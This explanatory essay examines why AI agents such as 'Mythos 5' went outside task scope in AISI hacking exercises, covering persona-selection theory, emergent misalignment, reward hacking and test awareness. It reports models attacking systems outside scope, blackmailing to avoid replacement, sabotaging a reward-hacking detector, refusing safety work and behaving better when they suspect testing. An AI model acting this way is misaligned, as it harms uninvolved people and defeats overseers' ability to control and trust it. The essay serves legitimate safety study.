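In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went outside the scope of its task far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models faced similar challenges, so the difference probably comes largely from how their developers trained them. Accounts differ on whether such training teaches a model to care about people or leaves it indifferent to them.

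On one account, a model gains most of its ability from being rewarded for finishing tasks, and training adds only a limited regard for people. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests, so it learns to hold back in situations similar to those it was trained on. In unfamiliar situations it is still capable but no longer holds back. λ, the weight an agent gives to harm, is then high in some situations and close to zero in others.

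On the more hopeful account, a model learns from human writing how considerate people think and act. Post-training then gives it a considerate character, which it keeps even in situations nobody prepared it for. So λ is roughly the same across situations, and any new ability goes to a character that already has some regard for people. If this account is right, Soares was wrong to predict that abilities would carry over to new situations better than good behaviour.

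The accounts differ on how far a lesson spreads. Suppose a developer teaches a model not to break into strangers' computers. If training adds only a thin layer of regard for people, the lesson may do nothing to stop the model from deceiving a stranger by email. If the lesson shapes the model's character, it should discourage that deception too. Bad lessons should then spread in the same way, and researchers can test this safely by teaching a small model one bad habit. If the model turns bad in general, that is evidence that lessons shape character, which is the mechanism behind the hopeful account.

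### Selecting a character

Anthropic set out that mechanism in *The persona selection model* (February 2026), which draws on earlier ideas about models playing characters. To predict human writing, a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people, real and fictional, and learn which traits go together. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. When developers reward an answer, the model shifts towards characters who would give that answer and picks up their other traits too.

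An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model initially treats its assistant as 90% likely to be considerate, 9% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious. Training then rewards the model for leaving a security flaw in a user's code without mentioning it. A considerate programmer would do this 0.1% of the time, a careless one 5% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching chance, then rescaling the results to total 100%, makes the assistant about 9% likely to be considerate, 43% likely to be careless and 48% likely to be malicious.

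| Character | At the start | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 90% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| Careless | 9% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 48% | 92% |

If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class, all three characters would be about equally willing to write it, so the example would leave the starting figures unchanged. The request can change what a behaviour implies about the model's character, and so what the model learns from it.

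Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, and Anthropic presents the account as a theory that may be incomplete. The theory leaves open whether post-training also gives a model aims that don't belong to any character. It relies heavily on pre-training, so it may describe models less well as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

The persona account also implies that fiction about AI can affect a model's behaviour, because the model may draw on it when inferring how an AI assistant behaves. In a 2025 simulation, Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This explanation fits the persona account well, but it is the developer's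 own belief about the cause.

### What a model learns from insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of harmful training in one area affecting a model's behavior in others. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

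On eight selected questions, the model gave answers hostile or dangerous to people about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. On a larger set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but had the user ask for insecure code for a class. This model did not become hostile, so the code by itself can't explain the first model's hostility. The first model seems to have learned something from the deception, much as the invented example would predict.

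The effect has also appeared in other models and with other training data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave hostile or harmful answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. Researchers at OpenAI also found it, and identified a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text from morally questionable characters. A model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they suppressed it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect.

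These results are strong evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, and the internal pattern supports the idea that a character is involved. But the persona account predicts a larger effect than the one observed. By the arithmetic above, 6,000 deceptive examples should have almost eliminated the considerate assistant, yet it still gave about four answers in five. The model may have learned to switch between characters, or it may have learned partly about code and partly about character.

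The resulting character also doesn't explain Mythos 5. A model that praises the enslavement of humans is malicious, at least in its answers, whereas the agents in the hacking incidents harmed strangers while trying to finish a job. To explain those incidents, training would have to select a careless or single-minded character, and rewarding a model for cutting corners seems more likely to do that than training it on insecure code.

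### When cheating leads to other misconduct

Reinforcement learning can accidentally reward cutting corners. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for example by making a faulty program appear to pass its tests.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Claude's development where those methods could work. One method was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

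Around the time the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misconduct also rose, although nobody had rewarded them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* lists hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools. In one test, researchers asked the model to work on code for a safety project that included a way to detect reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, producing a weaker detector than it could have.

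The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. As the thin-addition account predicts, the good lesson stayed close to the situations where the model had learned it. The study also supports the other account, because cheating on programming tasks had spread to sabotage.

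Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between what it said about the GitHub attack and what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They can't confirm this without details of the training, but MacDiarmid's experiment shows that training can produce this kind of gap.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a way to limit the spread from cheating to other misconduct. They changed one line of the model's training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, for instance because it would help the researchers understand their own training tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. The persona account explains this result easily, because someone who exploits a loophole with permission isn't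 a cheat.

This is encouraging about malice but less so about indifference. The inoculated model had still learned to take whatever route earned the score, but it had learned that this was allowed. A model with that habit might also use a stranger's server as a shortcut if nobody had clearly ruled it out. Researchers had also taught the model in this experiment how to cheat and given it many opportunities, so we can't use its rates to estimate how often cheating has this effect in ordinary training.

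### How newer models compare

Mythos 5 seems unusual. It began the GitHub attack far more readily than the three other models in Anthropic's replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found far less of this behaviour in newer models but disagreed about why.

AISI measured this most broadly in its 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario named a target that the model was allowed to attack and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the environment. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it held back, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

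| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
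| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly did so because it expected the attack to fail. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models that hold back for the second reason might attack more often if attacking became easier. GPT-5.5 might then resemble the dataset example's agent, which stopped asking for permission once it learned to find security holes.

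OpenAI's figures fit that worry. As its models became more capable, their attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for Astra. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, though Opus 4.8 often filled its context window and might have attacked more in longer runs. But the later Mythos 5.1 attacked in only about one run in 300, so greater ability does not have to bring more harm, at least in this kind of test.

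The same newer models did worse in Anthropic's own replication, which used a faulty hacking challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were each willing to take a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with rates of 1% and 0.3%, respectively, in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 was willing to do so in about 80% of the replication's runs.

The tests measured somewhat different actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the absence of a permitted solution may explain part of the gap, since a model has more to gain from harm when it can't solve its task any other way. Both models also often attacked when AISI had them take over Mythos 5's half-finished attack. Mythos 5.1's behaviour therefore depends heavily on whether it has another way to succeed and whether an attack is already under way, so a single number for how considerate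 it is would be misleading.

### Where the improvement came from

Anthropic examined its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series and found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, in which Claude explained away evidence of harm. These examples did not become more frequent over a training run, though researchers might expect them to if reward for finishing tasks had taught Claude to reason this way. This suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

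The result counts against a simple version of the thin-addition account, in which each rewarded task makes a model a little more reckless. It doesn't rule out subtler versions, in which rewards preserve a bias the model already had, or strengthen persistence in general without producing more biased reasoning during training. AISI suspects that training which favours finishing tasks is partly responsible, but calls its evidence for this relatively indirect.

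Anthropic has better evidence about a remedy. When it added more alignment training environments (practice tasks meant to teach good behaviour) to a model's reinforcement learning, it found less biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of the training. Because the model had not practised on that evaluation, some of what it learned must have carried over, as the character account would predict. How far it carried over is less clear, since a new evaluation can still resemble the practice tasks. Anthropic says only that the extra training may account for some of the improvement in its newest models.

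AI models may soon do much of this work themselves. Anthropic describes an August 2026 project by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in which Claude, without human direction at each step, trained other models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This could help safety research keep pace with AI development, but an automated researcher can raise a benchmark score without improving what the benchmark is meant to measure. Tests that the automated researcher never saw would show whether this had happened.

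A developer's own tests can mislead it in the same way. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 attacked about seven times as often. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so its tests missed the setting where the models differed most.

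Anthropic has since added a test of whether its model publishes harmful content to public package registries, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI. The system card for the newer Mythos 5.2, which thezvi discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the test. A test like this checks whether a known fault has gone, but it is weaker evidence about other faults. For example, Anthropic's alignment science blog notes substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also describes newer cases in which models altered records, hid a change to code or coached a person who was acting for them.

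### Whether the models recognise a test

AISI has another explanation for the improvement. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and newer Claude models suspect this more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say in their report of October 23, 2026, that they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

They distinguish two kinds of suspicion, which can distort results in opposite directions. In simulation awareness, a model recognises that the systems around it are artificial and may attack more freely because nobody would be hurt, which makes it look worse than it is. In evaluation awareness, as the report uses the term, the model recognises that someone is testing its conduct and may hold back, which makes it look better than it is.

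In AISI's scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the others, so Astra's 32% may overestimate what it would do to real people. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that its alignment was being tested, while newer Claude models raised it much more often. But Mythos 5 could often work out the scenario's purpose when the researchers asked about it afterwards, and it mentioned alignment in 45% of its answers.

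A rough calculation shows how much evaluation awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model attacks in a share a of the runs in which it suspects nothing, never attacks when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share s of all runs. The attack rate that researchers observe is then

a × (1 − s)

Mythos 5 rarely voiced suspicion, so we can assume that its attack rate was 60% when it suspected nothing. If Opus 5 were just as willing to attack when it suspected nothing, and never attacked when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to bring its rate down to 1%. Under the same assumptions, suspicion in about 63% of runs would explain the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's replication.

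So evaluation awareness could plausibly explain the whole fall in Anthropic's test, but it would have to be almost universal to explain all of the fall in AISI's. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but the calculation can't confirm it, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Researchers could compare only the runs in which neither model expressed suspicion, but those runs may still include some in which a model suspected a test.

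Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers saw awareness of being tested rise sharply with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared it to the way people behave better when they think someone cares. That is a fair reason not to infer a secret plan from a model's reaction to a test, but an agent that enters a stranger's server when it thinks nobody is watching can still harm that person.

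More realistic tests would help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. To check how realistic the set-up was, they asked models to tell its transcripts from records of real use, and none could do so reliably. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with safety work.

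This good behaviour is harder to dismiss as a performance, but it involves a different incentive to misbehave. A coding assistant can finish its work without sabotaging anything, whereas Mythos 5 attacked strangers because it had run out of permitted ways to finish its task.

Some behaviour may appear only after testing ends. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours of Mythos Preview emerged only after its staff had begun using the model under monitoring. The long, networked runs that worried the company were hard to test thoroughly in a short time.

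### Care, rules or recognition

A model may behave well in a test because it gives weight to the people it could harm, because a rule forbids the harmful action, or because it has recognised the test. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart if the test contains both a clear rule and signs that it is a test, so they have to remove those features.

Suppose the price-monitoring agent's context window contains clear warnings that it is overloading another firm's service. Three versions of the agent would behave differently as the setting changes.

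| Why the agent behaves well | No rule, but signs of a test | A rule, but no signs of a test | No rule and no signs of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives weight to harm | Slows down | Slows down | Slows down |
| It follows rules | Carries on | Slows down | Carries on |
| It recognises tests | Slows down | Carries on | Carries on |

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved most like the rule-follower, since knowing that the company was real had not stopped it but its operator's prohibition did. Mythos 5 was less reliable even at following rules. XenoSpectrum reports that some of AISI's prompts mistakenly prohibited the route to the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack that route in 7 of 10 such runs.

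It is harder to tell whether the newer models care about people. AISI's category "out of scope or harmful" combines a reason based on rules with one based on people. In the example AISI prints, Opus 5 calls an attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do", which sounds more like a rule. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that cares about people could reasonably act that way, since nobody was at risk, but an indifferent model could also use the simulation as an excuse. Because the surroundings really were simulated, the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

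A model can learn that something is wrong and still do it when it is profitable. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had previously described the practice as unethical.

A broad enough rule could prevent much of the harm that care would prevent. An agent that never touches a system its owner hasn't named will leave most strangers alone, whatever its reason for obeying. But the price-monitoring agent does its damage through a service that its owner did name, so no rule about scope would stop it, and its owner may not have thought to limit its queries.

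The last column of the table matters most for such an agent, but it is hard to study because any experiment may contain signs that it is an experiment. Records of ordinary work are less affected by this problem. Anthropic has published examples of unintended actions from its staff's own use of Claude as well as from tests. To estimate how a model treats strangers from such examples, researchers would also need to know how many runs were searched, and in how many of them the model could have gained something by doing harm.
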